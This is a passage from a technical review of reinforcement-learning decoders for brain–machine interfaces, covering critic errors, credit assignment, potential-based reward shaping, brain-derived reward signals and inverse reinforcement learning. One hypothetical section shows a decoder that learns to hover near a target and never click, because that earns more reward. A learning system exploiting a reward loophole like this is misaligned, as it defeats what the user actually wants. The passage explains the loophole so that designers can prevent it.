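They write that the decoder does not adapt when ρ is 0. In the printed equation, however, only the first term vanishes, and the second becomes μ(1 − xⱼ − Pⱼ)xᵢ. For the node in the earlier example, this changes the weight by 0.05 × (−0.9) × 0.5 = −0.0225, nearly half of a full penalty, whether the critic labelled the action right or wrong.

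The equation also oddly penalises some actions that the critic labels correct. At a confidence of 0.5, for example, such a label lowers the node's weight by 0.01. Multiplying the whole original update by ρ would match the description in the text. The weight would then stay the same at zero confidence and change by half the usual amount at a confidence of 0.5.

The reported results suggest that this may be more than a printing error. With a perfect critic, the decoder averaged about six mistakes in 100 synthetic trials. If it skipped a random half of its updates, each stage of learning would last about twice as long, so it should make at most 12 mistakes. But with the 50% accurate critic, the version meant to skip wrong feedback made 30. A leftover penalty after each wrong label may explain the difference. If it does, the simulations understate how much a decoder would gain from fully ignoring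 wrong feedback.

The group's follow-up paper, *Feedback for reinforcement learning based brain-machine interfaces using confidence metrics* (2017), describes the intended behaviour. When confidence is low, the decoder ignores the feedback and leaves its weights unchanged. When confidence is high (above 0.2), it learns normally. In the "ambiguous" range in between, it learns more slowly, at a rate that depends on the confidence. The equation printed in 2014 could not produce this behaviour, though a rule that multiplies the whole update by ρ could.

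The follow-up also made the critic more realistic. Its reward signal came from a model of the nucleus accumbens, and a threshold near the decision boundary filtered out doubtful feedback. This made the decoder more accurate and stable. Initial training took only ten trials, and each later session started with the previous session's weights. But both the reward signal and the motor signals were synthetic. Girdler and colleagues list the paper among studies that base reward on nucleus accumbens activity, so readers could think the confidence measure had worked on real recordings.

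### Recent decoders and imperfect feedback

Newer decoders cope better with drift, but this does not mean they can cope with a bad critic. Zhou and Basu (2025) designed one that needs little enough computation to run inside a brain implant. It divides horizontal and vertical speed into four classes each and receives only right-or-wrong feedback on its choice of class. The software generates this feedback by comparing the choice with the true label, so it is always correct.

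The decoder adapted well under these conditions. Zhou and Basu first tested it on recordings made over nine days from one monkey. By the second day, a fixed decoder explained almost none of the variation in the monkey's movement speed, while the learning decoder usually explained 50–60%. In a closed-loop test with a simulated user, they removed 30 of the 46 artificial neurons. The learning decoder needed about 60 trials to bring the average time to reach a target back to around one second.

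False rewards can be dangerous too with Banditron, one of their learning rules. Banditron usually picks the class with the highest score but occasionally tries one at random. Because random tries are rare, it makes a larger update when one succeeds. Suppose there are four classes and the decoder picks at random a tenth of the time. For an input of 1, a reward for the usual choice raises that class's weight by only 0.08, and a penalty lowers it by 1. A reward for a randomly chosen alternative raises that class's weight by 40. This makes sense when every reward is correct, but a single false one could undo a great deal of learning. Zhou and Basu did not test the decoder with wrong feedback.

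They point out that biological sources can supply right-or-wrong signals like those their decoder uses, but the timing is harder to match. Their decoder received feedback every 4 milliseconds with the monkey recordings and every 10 milliseconds in the closed-loop test, whereas Roset and colleagues' critic analysed brain activity from 150 to 700 milliseconds after each action. Such a critic could evaluate a completed choice, but not each of a hundred small movements a second.

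If feedback is unreliable, designers can also reduce its share of the total reward. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* tested this with a robot whose reward combined its task performance with a person's brain response to its mistakes. The robot's success rate was 22% without the brain-derived reward, 37% when that reward had a weight of 0.3, and 14% at a weight of 0.5. The results varied too much around these averages to establish the best weight. Because the learner was a robot, the experiment also did not test a decoder and a user adapting to each other.

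An interface can also use error signals without learning from them. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (2026) trained a classifier to detect from people's cortical activity when their control was going wrong, sometimes before the error was visible. The interface used these detections to reduce errors during the movement. Participants succeeded more often and found the task easier, and those with the poorest initial control benefited most. A false alarm disturbs the current movement but, unlike a false penalty in a learning decoder, does not change the weights used for later ones.

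## Designing rewards for continuous movement

A cursor that moves continuously is harder to label good or bad than a robot that goes left or right once per trial. At 50 commands a second, a three-second movement takes 150 commands, and few of them are plainly right or wrong. A command that points slightly too far left may be harmless early on but cause a miss near the target. The designer must decide which moments to reward, and each option requires guessing where the user wanted to go and how.

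### One reward for hundreds of commands

If the decoder gets a single reward when the cursor reaches the target, it has to work out which of the 150 commands helped. *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (2016) describes this credit-assignment problem as how to assign reward to past actions that may have contributed to the present state.

A common remedy is the eligibility trace, the fading record of recent actions that the rats' decoder used. Each step back in time multiplies an action's share of the correction by γλ, so γλ has to suit the command rate. With γλ = 0.8 and ten commands a second, a command sent one second before the reward gets about 11% of the correction. At 50 commands a second, it gets about 0.001%, and the designer would have to raise γλ to about 0.96 to restore the 11%.

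Traces also assign credit only by timing. When the rats' decoder first moved to the right and then reached the left-hand lever, the reward strengthened the wasted movements too, though less than the later ones. The decoder needs many trials to distinguish helpful movements from wasted ones, which it can do because the helpful ones precede success more often.

A decoder rewarded only at the target cannot start learning until it gets there by chance. If it picks one of eight directions at random and needs four correct steps in a row, it reaches the target about once in 4,096 attempts, far more than the marmosets were willing to make in a session. Bae and colleagues ran into this problem when they replayed a monkey's recordings through a decoder that took several steps per trial. With a reward only at the target, it learned extremely slowly.

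The user has a credit-assignment problem too. According to PsyPost's *Scientists reveal a simple feedback tweak that could improve human-machine interface control*, a person who fails at a movement with several steps cannot tell from a single failure signal at the end which part went wrong. But someone steering a cursor can watch it throughout the movement, while a decoder with a single final reward gets no feedback along the way.

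### What each reward assumes about the user

Engineers call a reward that comes only at the end sparse, and one that comes at nearly every step dense. A dense reward usually speeds up learning, but the designer has to assume more about what the user wants:

| When the decoder earns reward | Simple formula | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 1 for reaching the target, otherwise 0 | The user wanted this target |
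| For progress at each step | Old distance to the target minus new distance | The user wanted this target throughout, and getting closer is good |
| For matching an ideal path | Minus the gap between the actual and the ideal velocity | The user wanted this target, by this route and at this speed |

Suppose a user steers a robot arm around a laptop to reach a mug behind it. A reward given at the end is the same for every successful route. A reward for progress towards the mug penalises the detour while the arm is moving away. A reward for matching a path can allow for the detour only if the designer knew about the laptop.

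When the sparse reward failed, Bae and colleagues used a graded one, based on a score G for every cursor position. G peaked at the target and fell much faster to the sides than along the line from the starting point. The decoder received G as its reward wherever G was above 0.1, and −0.6 everywhere else. In tests with three or four targets and two or four steps per trial, the decoder's success rate averaged more than 60% after one pass through the recordings and eventually exceeded 70% for every target. When it chose only one direction per trial, the same method reached 99% with four targets.

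A reward for matching an ideal path largely avoids the credit-assignment problem because it scores each command separately. It also removes much of the reason to use reinforcement learning. If the designer knows the ideal velocity at each moment, supervised learning can use that velocity directly as a label. The reward gives only the size of the error, while the label also gives its direction.

### How a decoder can learn to hover

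Dense rewards can also reward the wrong behaviour. In a hypothetical example, a decoder controls both the cursor and the click that selects a target. It receives a reward of 1 for every step the cursor spends near the target and 10 for selecting it, which ends the trial. The designer added the smaller reward to guide the cursor towards the target.

With a discount factor of 0.95, staying near the target for ever is worth

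1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20

Selecting the target at once is worth 10, while waiting k steps and then selecting it is worth 20 − 10 × 0.95ᵏ. This value grows with k, so waiting another step is always better, and the decoder learns not to select. A user who tries to click would see the cursor sit on the target and do nothing, even though the decoder would be maximising the reward its designer specified.

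The designer could raise the reward for selecting above 20, but the threshold depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, hovering is worth 100, so the reward for selecting would have to exceed 100. Designers of rewards for an automatic assistant that shares control of the device have to look for the same kind of loophole.

The optional partial reward in the rat experiment had a similar weakness in principle. At a position where its exponential term was 0.5, the decoder earned 0.49 per step. Three steps there would earn more than finishing the reach, at least before discounting, and the decoder could hold the arm there because staying put was one of its 27 actions. The rats' decoders evidently did not settle into this behaviour, since their reaches took little more than a second on average.

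### Rewarding progress without rewarding delay

Potential-based shaping gives guidance at every step without this incentive. The designer assigns each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states closer to the goal. When the device moves from state s to state s', the decoder receives an extra reward

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The decoder earns something for arriving in a better state and loses about as much for leaving it. In the hovering example, the designer would drop the reward of 1 per step and set Φ to 1 near the target, 0 elsewhere and 0 once the trial has ended. The extra rewards are then:

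- Moving into the area near the target: 0.95 × 1 − 0 = +0.95
- Staying there for a step: 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05
- Leaving, or ending the trial by selecting: 0 − 1 = −1

For a cursor that is already near the target, the totals change as follows:

| What the decoder does next | Original reward | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Selects at once | 10 | 9 |
| Waits one step, then selects | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| Hovers for ever | 20 | −1 |

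Selecting at once is now the best option. Moving in and out of the area earns nothing either, because the discounted loss for leaving cancels the gain for entering. If the formula rewarded approach but ignored retreat, moving the cursor back and forth would keep earning rewards.

The method works for any choice of potential because the extra rewards cancel when added up over a trial. Each step adds the potential of the new state, and the next step subtracts it again. For a trial of T steps,

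F(0) + γF(1) + … + γᵀ⁻¹F(T−1) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the potential is 0 at the end of the trial, the total is −Φ(s_0). This total depends only on where the trial started, so it adds the same amount to every course of action and cannot change which is best. If the trial never ends, the first term shrinks to zero and the result is the same.

The designer still needs the correct target. Suppose the user wants the mug but the system assumes the telephone. If the final reward comes when the user confirms getting the mug, a potential that peaks at the telephone only slows learning, because it guides early movements the wrong way. If the system instead gives the final reward for reaching the telephone, the decoder learns to fetch the telephone, and shaping speeds this up.

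### From one verdict per trial to guidance along the way

An earlier step towards continuous control was to make decoder updates fast enough. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Fast Self-Recalibrating Decoder for Intracortical Brain–Machine Interface*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2020) used recordings from two monkeys, one reaching to three positions and the other grasping objects of three shapes. The decoder chose one of the three options from 300 milliseconds of brain activity, so it still made only one decision per trial.

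The size of its update depended on how surprising the reward was. After a correct choice, the reward r was 1, and the decoder compared it with the reward it had expected, E(r):

δ = r − E(r)

f(δ) = δ / (1 − δ)

The change in the weights was proportional to f(δ). After a correct choice, f(δ) was 3 if the expected reward had been 0.25 and 0.11 if it had been 0.9. After a wrong choice, f(δ) was −1.

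Zhang and colleagues made three additions to this older method. They projected new recordings onto the main patterns found in the earlier data, which reduced the effect of drift. They trained on a small set of recent trials instead of all the trials so far. They also skipped the update when the decoder had already given the correct choice a probability above 90%. The table shows the percentage of correct choices when the initial calibration used data from the day before, or from longer before within the same week:

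| Decoder | M, day before | M, longer gap | B, day before | B, longer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, left fixed | 67.8 | 45.1 | 70.4 | 42.5 |
| Older reward-learning network, left fixed | 75.9 | 60.1 | 79.5 | 61.1 |
| Same network, learning from reward | 73.9 | 60.5 | 81.7 | 76.0 |
| Standard classifier, retrained on the day's data | 85.9 | 84.2 | 85.1 | 77.1 |
| New reward-learning decoder | 89.8 | 86.5 | 91.0 | 89.3 |

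Learning from reward did not help the older network with monkey M, and with monkey B it helped a lot only after the longer gap. The three additions made a larger and more consistent difference than learning from reward did.

The new decoder also beat the classifier retrained with labels, but this does not show that rewards work better than labels. As in the marmoset experiments, the two decoders used different types of algorithm, and the classifier stayed fixed after training while the new decoder kept updating.

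The average update took about 5 milliseconds instead of 391 for monkey M, and 4 instead of 298 for monkey B. An update that short would fit between commands to a cursor that moves 50 times a second. But faster updates do not solve the credit-assignment problem, because the decoder still needs feedback to learn from at each step.

In *Kernel-Based Actor-Critic Learning Framework for Autonomous Brain Control on Trajectory*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took that guidance from the brain. Their task had three levers, and the subject could change direction at any point before reaching one. The actor produced a continuous path. The critic, in the textbook sense of the term, used activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to estimate how promising the current state was.

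A standard actor–critic method grades each movement by the change in this estimate. Suppose the estimated value rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the discount factor is 0.95 and no reward has arrived yet. The temporal-difference error is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.075, so the movement becomes more likely. If the value falls to 0.3, the error is −0.115. This is the shaping formula with the estimated value in place of Φ, and the designer need not supply a distance to the target at every step. But as with any reward read from the brain, the decoder can learn the wrong movements if the activity changes for an unrelated reason.

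Song and colleagues compared their method with a decoder that used good-or-bad rewards read from the brain along with a delayed external reward. In data from two rats, the new method learned faster, reached targets sooner and ended up closer to them. These results support graded guidance over occasional good-or-bad rewards, but they come from only two animals, and the new method also changed how the decoder produced movement.

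Shen, in *Building towards an autonomous brain-machine interface in a reinforcement learning framework*, added guidance during the trial for a similar reason. If the task is complicated, the subject may give up before the decoder has learned the mapping. Shen updated the decoder before the final reward, using prefrontal activity recorded when the subject received sensory feedback, and this made learning faster.

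### Correcting a decoded path

In *Learning Residual Kinematic Corrections for Continuous Neural Decoding via Reinforcement Learning*, Li, McShane and colleagues (2026) rewarded their system for matching an ideal path. They kept an existing decoder fixed and trained a second program to correct its output. Ten adults made or imagined reaching movements to four targets while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Each person completed ten sessions, half with a flat screen and half in virtual reality.

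At each step t, the fixed decoder estimated the velocity of the hand in three dimensions. The second program added a correction, and its reward was the negative distance between the result and the target velocity:

v(t) = v_decoder(t) + v_correction(t)

r(t) = −‖v(t) − v_target(t)‖

In a hypothetical example along one axis, the decoder gives 0.10, the target velocity is 0.16 and the correction is 0.05. The corrected velocity is then 0.15 and the reward is −0.01. This reward was the program's only information about the target velocity during training. Its inputs were the decoder's output, its own previous corrected velocity and the time since the movement began, and did not include brain signals.

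Li and colleagues trained the decoder and the correction on the first session with each display and tested them on the next four. They measured how closely the resulting path followed the target path, where a correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly:

| Method | Flat screen | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed decoder | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Decoder trained on the previous session | 0.56 | 0.65 |
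| Decoder trained and tested on the same session | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Fixed decoder with learned correction | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The correction also reduced the typical distance from the target path by about 40% on a flat screen and 38% in virtual reality. Its small advantage in correlation over the decoder trained on the same session could be due to chance.

Much of these gains may come from the time input. Every movement in the data lasted exactly two seconds, and Li and colleagues report that performance dropped significantly without that input. With the flat screen, the correction raised the correlation on one axis from 0.75 to 0.98, but on another only from 0.12 to 0.28. One would expect this if reaches to all four targets had a similar shape along the first axis but different shapes along the second. The program could then learn the common shape from the time alone, but would still depend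 on the decoder for any information about which target the person meant. A program that received only the time would have been a useful comparison.

It is also unclear what reinforcement learning contributed. A correction does not change the next target velocity, so this task has almost no delayed consequences to learn. Supervised training could have used the same target velocities to predict the error directly.

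At home, no tone signals the start of a reach to the software, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on time is a problem for such use. The limit on the size of each correction also needs careful tuning. If it is too small, the program hardly improves on the decoder, and if it is too large, the corrected movement can veer away from the target.

### Why a replay cannot show how a user would react

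Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both replayed recordings, so neither the monkeys nor the people saw what the new system would have done. The monkeys had used their own hands, while the people in Li and colleagues' study had seen movements that blended the original decoder's output with the target path. Song and colleagues used data from rats in a brain-control task, but that alone does not establish that the new decoder was moving the device when the data were recorded.

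If a new decoder sends the cursor too far to the right, a live user steers left, and their brain activity then reflects that attempt. In a replay, the brain activity still reflects where the cursor, or the person's own hand, was in the original session. The replay may make the decoder look worse than it is, because the user cannot correct its errors, or better, because the user never becomes confused or stops trying. With Li and colleagues' correction, a person who paused halfway through a reach might see the hand carry on, and no recording shows how their brain activity would then change.

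Replays can also be easier than live control for reasons unrelated to feedback. With two targets, Bae and colleagues' decoder chose the correct direction in 44% of trials on its first pass through 43 recorded trials, and in 99% by the third. A live decoder can learn from each trial only once unless it stores them. The recordings also contained only the monkey's successful trials, and the researchers used the whole data set to choose how to scale the signals. In their live test with a marmoset, accuracy fell from 90% on the first day to between 77% and 84% on the next three. On the third day the animal seemed less engaged, and some of its brain activity for one target looked like its activity for the other.

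Chen, Zhang and Wang tested continuous control live in *Kernel Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Adaptive Decoder Facilitates Stable and Continuous Brain Control Tasks*, in which rats steered with a decoder that combined reinforcement learning with a model that kept the movement smooth. The rats completed more trials and responded faster with this decoder than with a Kalman filter, a standard method that blends each new reading with a prediction of how the device will move. The new decoder's performance also remained stable over days. The reward signal may account for only part of the improvement, because the new decoder could also represent more complex relations between brain activity and movement than a Kalman filter can.

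## Reward signals and preferences inferred from animal brains

Researchers have placed a second set of electrodes in an area of the rat brain that responds to reward and trained a critic on the recordings, so that a reward read from the brain could replace the experimenter's.

### A critic in the nucleus accumbens

Mahmoudi and Sanchez chose the nucleus accumbens because it connects the brain's reward and movement systems. They first recorded from it in three rats that pressed a left or right lever for water. In the two seconds before the press, 63% of the 66 neurons fired differently than before the light came on. Some changed in the same way before either lever, while others became more active before one and less active before the other. This suggested that a critic could evaluate a movement while it was under way.

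The researchers then tested the learning rule in simulations with artificial neurons and four targets. The decoder's feedback was the cosine of the angle between its movement and the direct path to the target, which is 1 for a movement straight towards the target, 0 for one at right angles and −1 for one directly away. When the researchers shuffled the motor neurons' preferred directions, the decoder performed perfectly again after about 100 trials. The cosine stood in for accumbens activity, but it was a precise external reward because computing it requires the target's position.

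In the experiment with real brain activity, one rat had electrodes in both the motor cortex (20 neurons) and the nucleus accumbens (23 neurons). It had learned that water came when a robot arm outside the cage reached the lit lever. In some training trials the robot went to the other lever, and the rat heard a tone and got no water. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers labelled the accumbens activity +1 when the robot moved towards the target and −1 when it moved away.
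2. They trained a small neural network, the critic, to predict these labels from the activity in half of the trials.
3. They fixed the critic's weights and tested it on the other half, where it was right 72% of the time.
4. In the test trials, an actor with random starting weights chose among 12 directions from motor cortex activity and learned from the critic's output.

After 16 of the 40 test trials, the actor reached the target every time. With random feedback in place of the critic's, it reached the target only once. The actor could do better than its critic because it received feedback at every step, which let random errors average out.

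Having only one target made the task easier. By the end, the actor assigned the highest value to a single action, moving forward, right and up. A decoder that ignored the motor cortex and always chose that action would also have succeeded every time. The accumbens feedback evidently carried enough information to pick one direction out of 12, but the experiment did not show that the decoder had learned to infer what the rat wanted, which a second target would have tested.

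The single target also makes the critic harder to interpret. Moving towards the target always meant moving in the same direction, so the critic may have relied partly on activity that reflected the arm's direction rather than the rat's evaluation of the movement. Mahmoudi and Sanchez also did not train the same actor with an external reward, so the loss in performance from using the brain signal instead is unknown.

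### Reading success and failure from the prefrontal cortex

In *Modelling mPFC Activities in Reinforcement Learning Framework for Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019), Shen, Zhang and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex, the area that Song and colleagues later used to guide continuous movement. They trained a classifier on these recordings to separate rewarded from unrewarded trials in a two-lever task. A decoder that learned from the classifier's output was 94.8% accurate, very close to the accuracy of one that learned from the external reward.

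Those results left open whether the signal would be usable while an animal was still learning. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Task Learning Over Multi-Day Recording via Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used recordings made over several days as rats learned a new task. Salim (2023), who summarised the study in slides with the same title, reports that there were six rats. They had already learned to press one lever and now had to work out which of two levers each cue called for. The system handled each trial as follows:

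1. A classifier identified the cue from prefrontal activity. It was right 83.9% of the time once the rats had mastered the task.
2. The decoder used motor cortex activity to choose between the high lever, the low lever and no press.
3. A classifier used the prefrontal activity after the action, together with the identified cue, to decide whether the trial had been rewarded.
4. The decoder updated its weights with this result before the next trial.

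The reward classifier was 87.5% accurate on average. The same kind of classifier reached only 62.2% with motor cortex activity, so the second set of electrodes improved accuracy considerably. With the prefrontal critic, the decoder again performed almost as well as with the external reward. The full system also beat a conventional decoder that used motor cortex activity and external reward, but the two differed in input as well as reward, so the extra recordings may explain the improvement.

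This test was a replay, which is a particular weakness when rewards are derived from brain activity. The rats pressed the levers themselves, so their prefrontal activity reflected the outcome of their own press. If the decoder chose the low lever when the rat had pressed the high one, the rat's brain could not react to the mistake because the rat never saw it. In live use, the critic would have to read the brain's response to mistakes the device had just made.

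The labels also limit what the critic can learn. Shen and colleagues trained it to tell trials with water from trials without, and the experimenter had decided which presses earned water. The experimenter therefore still defined success, even though the decoder learned from brain activity. A perfect critic would reproduce the external reward exactly. If a rat had preferred the lever that earned nothing, a critic that detected this preference would have scored worse.

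Such a critic could still be useful if, after training on tasks with known outcomes, it could recognise success in tasks where nobody supplies the outcome. To test this, researchers would have to train the critic on one task and use it, unchanged, in another with different visuals, sounds and rewards.

The reward signal would also have to last. In a thesis on the same brain area, *Modeling the local field potential in the medial prefrontal cortex*, Wang warns that long-term implants may lose spikes as a source of reward information. Wang turned to local field potentials, the slower voltage waves that many cells produce together.

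### Satisfaction, food, surprise or arousal

Brain activity can differ between success and failure without reflecting a judgement of the device. The table lists four explanations for the difference, each with an experiment that could help distinguish it and its consequence for a decoder.

| What the activity may reflect | How to test it | Consequence for the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Expected food | Let the animal eat until it is full | Correct movements earn less reward after a meal |
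| Surprise | Compare expected with unexpected successes | Correct movements earn less once the user expects them |
| Arousal or attention | Play a sudden noise while the device works normally | Feedback follows the user's alertness |
| Satisfaction with the device | Give the same food whether or not the device follows the command | Feedback follows what the user wanted |

The rat experiments could not separate these explanations because the rats received water when they acted correctly. Burgos Robles and Quirk (2016) came closer to separating action from food by giving rats sucrose pellets for only some of their lever presses. About a quarter of the neurons in two parts of the medial prefrontal cortex responded strongly to rewarded presses but not to unrewarded ones. Since the action was the same each time, the difference is more likely to reflect the food, or cues that came with it, than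 a judgement that the rat had pressed correctly.

A successful classifier does not show that its electrodes are in an area that evaluates outcomes. Soma, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Distribution of Reward Representation in the Cortical and Hippocampal Regions*, compared six brain areas in 33 rats that chose between a left and a right pedal. A classifier could distinguish rewarded from unrewarded trials better than chance using neurons from any of the areas, including the primary motor cortex. It did best with the hippocampus, which is best known for its role in memory. The rats got a drop of sweetened water after a correct choice and heard an error sound after a wrong one, so the classifier could have used activity related to taste, licking or the sound. Soma and colleagues also averaged each neuron's activity over many trials, whereas a critic has to classify each trial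 separately.

The medial prefrontal cortex carries other information too. In *Population analyses reveal heterogenous encoding in the medial prefrontal cortex*, rats collected food while a robot threatened them. The same groups of neurons reflected the animal's location in one part of the arena and its decisions about escape in another. A classifier could predict whether the rat would avoid the robot up to six seconds before it pulled its head back. Shen also estimated a rat's engagement in its task from activity in this area, and found that adjusting the decoder's learning to this estimate improved control. This is a sensible use of the signal, but it shows that a critic could misclassify a user's boredom as dissatisfaction.

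Mahmoudi and Sanchez noted that the nucleus accumbens gets used to a familiar goal over time and may then give weaker feedback. Partly for this reason, they gradually reduced the decoder's learning rate to zero in their simulations once it had mastered a task. Without some such protection, the weaker feedback could lead a decoder to rate good movements lower.

### Value signals in monkeys

The orbitofrontal cortex, an area further down in the frontal lobe, carries signals about how much an animal values the options in front of it. In *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025) asked whether a decoder could use these signals to predict a choice. Two monkeys each looked at two items, one after the other, and pressed a lever to choose one. Each item was worth between one and five drops of juice, and some items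 that looked different were worth the same amount.

The researchers replayed 23 recording sessions, each with about 28 neurons. The decoder received 600 milliseconds of activity from around the time the monkey looked at the second item. Its reward was 1 if it predicted the monkey's choice and 0 otherwise. The label came from the animal's own decision rather than from a rule about which choice was correct.

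The decoder predicted choices better than chance even when both items were worth the same amount of juice. This is the most interesting result for a brain–machine interface, because a signal that reflected only the number of drops could not have distinguished those items. The result is consistent with activity that followed the monkey's preference at that moment. A habit could also contribute, for example if a monkey often chose the item it had looked at last and the decoder learned this tendency.

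The decoder made many mistakes even when one item was worth much more and the monkeys chose it almost every time. Rouse and colleagues contrast this with motor interfaces, which can distinguish left reaches from right ones almost without error. They also tried to predict choices sooner by forecasting the rest of the brain activity, but this helped only when they gave the forecasting model data on which items were on the screen.

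The study suggests that the signal reflected subjective value rather than a simple count of food, but it did not test whether surprise or arousal could explain it. A valuable item may also be more exciting, and the monkeys may have paid more attention to it. The signal came before the choice, so it reflected what the monkey wanted, not whether a device had delivered it. A system could judge delivery by first decoding the preferred item and then checking whether the device went to it. With two options, if the decoding were right 70% of the time, the feedback could be right only about 70% of the time, even if the system tracked the device perfectly.

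Rouse and colleagues add that values change with context and appetite. An umbrella is useful in the rain, and juice becomes less attractive to a monkey that has had plenty. The value of each item in their task stayed fixed within a session, so they could not test whether the decoder would track such changes.

### Working backwards from choices to rewards

Rouse and colleagues trained their decoder to predict choices. Inverse reinforcement learning goes further by inferring the reward that would explain those choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell, who wanted to model how people and animals learn and to find rewards that could guide artificial agents. Engineers have since used it to infer what human drivers care about and to steer self-driving cars based on those preferences.

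The method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. A common one is that the animal usually picks the better action but sometimes picks another, and does so more often when their values are close:

P(a | x) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ exp Q(x, b)

Q has the same meaning as in Q-learning, and the sum runs over all available actions b. For two actions, A and B, this gives

log [P(A | x) / P(B | x)] = Q(x, A) − Q(x, B)

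The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A. An animal that chooses A on 70% of trials has log-odds of log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, so the method infers that A is worth 0.85 more than B. If the trial ends with the choice, this is also the difference in reward. In longer tasks, part of an action's value comes from where it leads, and the algorithm has to subtract that part:

r(x, a) = Q(x, a) − γ E[V(x')]

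V(x') is the value of the next state, and E is the average over the states that might follow.

*NeuRL* (2022) first infers a reward from a rat's behaviour, then learns a function that maps the rat's neural signals to that reward. In principle, a critic built this way could still estimate the reward from neural signals when there is no behaviour to observe.

Tan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Reward Function from Medial Prefrontal Cortex Cortical Activity*, used inverse Q-learning, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, to infer a reward function from prefrontal recordings of one rat that was learning which of two levers to press. A decoder trained with the inferred reward performed about as well as one trained with the external reward.

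### From hidden brain states to a trained decoder

The recordings had too many dimensions for this method to work easily. Even if each of 16 neurons could only be silent or active, there would be 65,536 possible patterns, and a rat that completes a few hundred trials would hardly ever produce the same one twice. An algorithm that treats each pattern as a separate state would have almost no data on any of them. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *State-space Model Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Reward Function Estimation*, first reduced the activity to a few numbers and got more accurate and stable reward estimates.

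In *Hidden Brain State-Based Internal Evaluation Using Kernel Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined this reduction with a faster way of learning and tested the combination on prefrontal recordings from rats doing a two-lever task.

**Finding the hidden state.** A state-space model assumes that a few unobserved numbers, z, drive the activity of all the recorded neurons, y. In its simplest form,

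z(t) = M z(t−1) + noise

y(t) = C z(t) + noise

The matrix M describes how the hidden state changes from one moment to the next, and C describes how that state appears in the recordings. The model estimates a hidden state that explains the current activity and follows plausibly from the previous state. Principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method, also compresses many signals into a few numbers but ignores their order in time.

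**Comparing states with a kernel.** The method then has to learn three functions of the hidden state: the policy, the reward and the Q values. A kernel measures how similar two states are, so that experience with one can inform the estimate for another. With a Gaussian kernel, a common choice, an estimate takes the form

f(z) = Σ αᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Each zᵢ is a stored state, αᵢ is its learned weight, and σ sets how far each stored state's influence extends. Suppose there are two stored states with weights of 1 and −1, and a new state lies 0.5σ from the first and 2σ from the second. The similarities are 0.88 and 0.14, so the estimate is about 0.75. The new state gets a value close to its nearest neighbour's, even though the rat has never been in exactly that state. Tan and colleagues used kernels to make the policy, reward and Q-value estimates converge faster.

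The algorithm infers which rewards and Q values would make the rat's actions sensible. The state values then indicate how promising each hidden brain state was. A state value is less direct than a preference for one lever over another, because it depends on the actions the rat took in that state and the states that followed.

The decoder updates its weights using the inferred reward instead of the external one. Tan and colleagues compared decoders trained with four rewards: one designed by hand, and one each from plain inverse reinforcement learning, a version that used PCA, and the new method.

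The new method's state values were stable and matched the rats' behaviour, and its decoder performed better and more consistently over several days than the other three. Evaluation signals also drift. A hidden state may help because population patterns can persist when single neurons change, as in Bashford and colleagues' recordings.

The advantage over the hand-designed reward is harder to interpret. The inferred reward may have captured the rat's own evaluation, or it may have given more detailed guidance, which can speed up learning whatever its source. Decoding performance cannot distinguish these explanations, because a reward that encoded only the correct lever might also train an excellent decoder without reflecting the rat's own evaluation.

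The task also makes it hard to distinguish the rat's own preferences from the experimenter's reward. A rat that has learned to press the correct lever for water behaves as if it shared the experimenter's reward, so the algorithm will infer roughly that reward. Inverse reinforcement learning removes the need to label each trial as good or bad, but the experimenter's choice of task still shapes the behaviour. A better test would provide the same amount of water for pressing either lever, as in the monkeys' trials with equally valuable items, and check whether the inferred reward predicts which lever the rat prefers that day.

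### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

More data would not remove a deeper ambiguity. If a rat chooses A on 70% of trials that end with the choice, all of these rewards explain its behaviour equally well:

| Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.45 | −0.40 |
| −0.15 | −1.00 |

The difference is 0.85 in every row. The rat's choices show that it prefers A, but not whether it likes both options, only one or neither. A decoder that compares the two rewards would learn the same thing from every row. A decoder that uses only each reward's sign, like the marmosets', would penalise neither action in the first row, B in the second and both in the third.

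In tasks with several steps, the ambiguity can differ from state to state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the proof that behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to a potential, even if the choice model and the discount factor are correct. This is the potential Φ from reward shaping. For any Φ, the reward

r'(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ E[Φ(x')] − Φ(x)

leads to exactly the same choices as r. The property that made shaping safe for designers, that it does not change the best behaviour, prevents an observer from working out which reward the animal had.

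Changing r to r' lowers the value of each state by Φ(x), so almost any set of values for Tan and colleagues' brain states would predict the same behaviour. Their algorithm must add an assumption to settle on one set. Stable estimates over several days show that it applies this assumption consistently, which is useful, but they cannot show that the rat valued one brain state above another.

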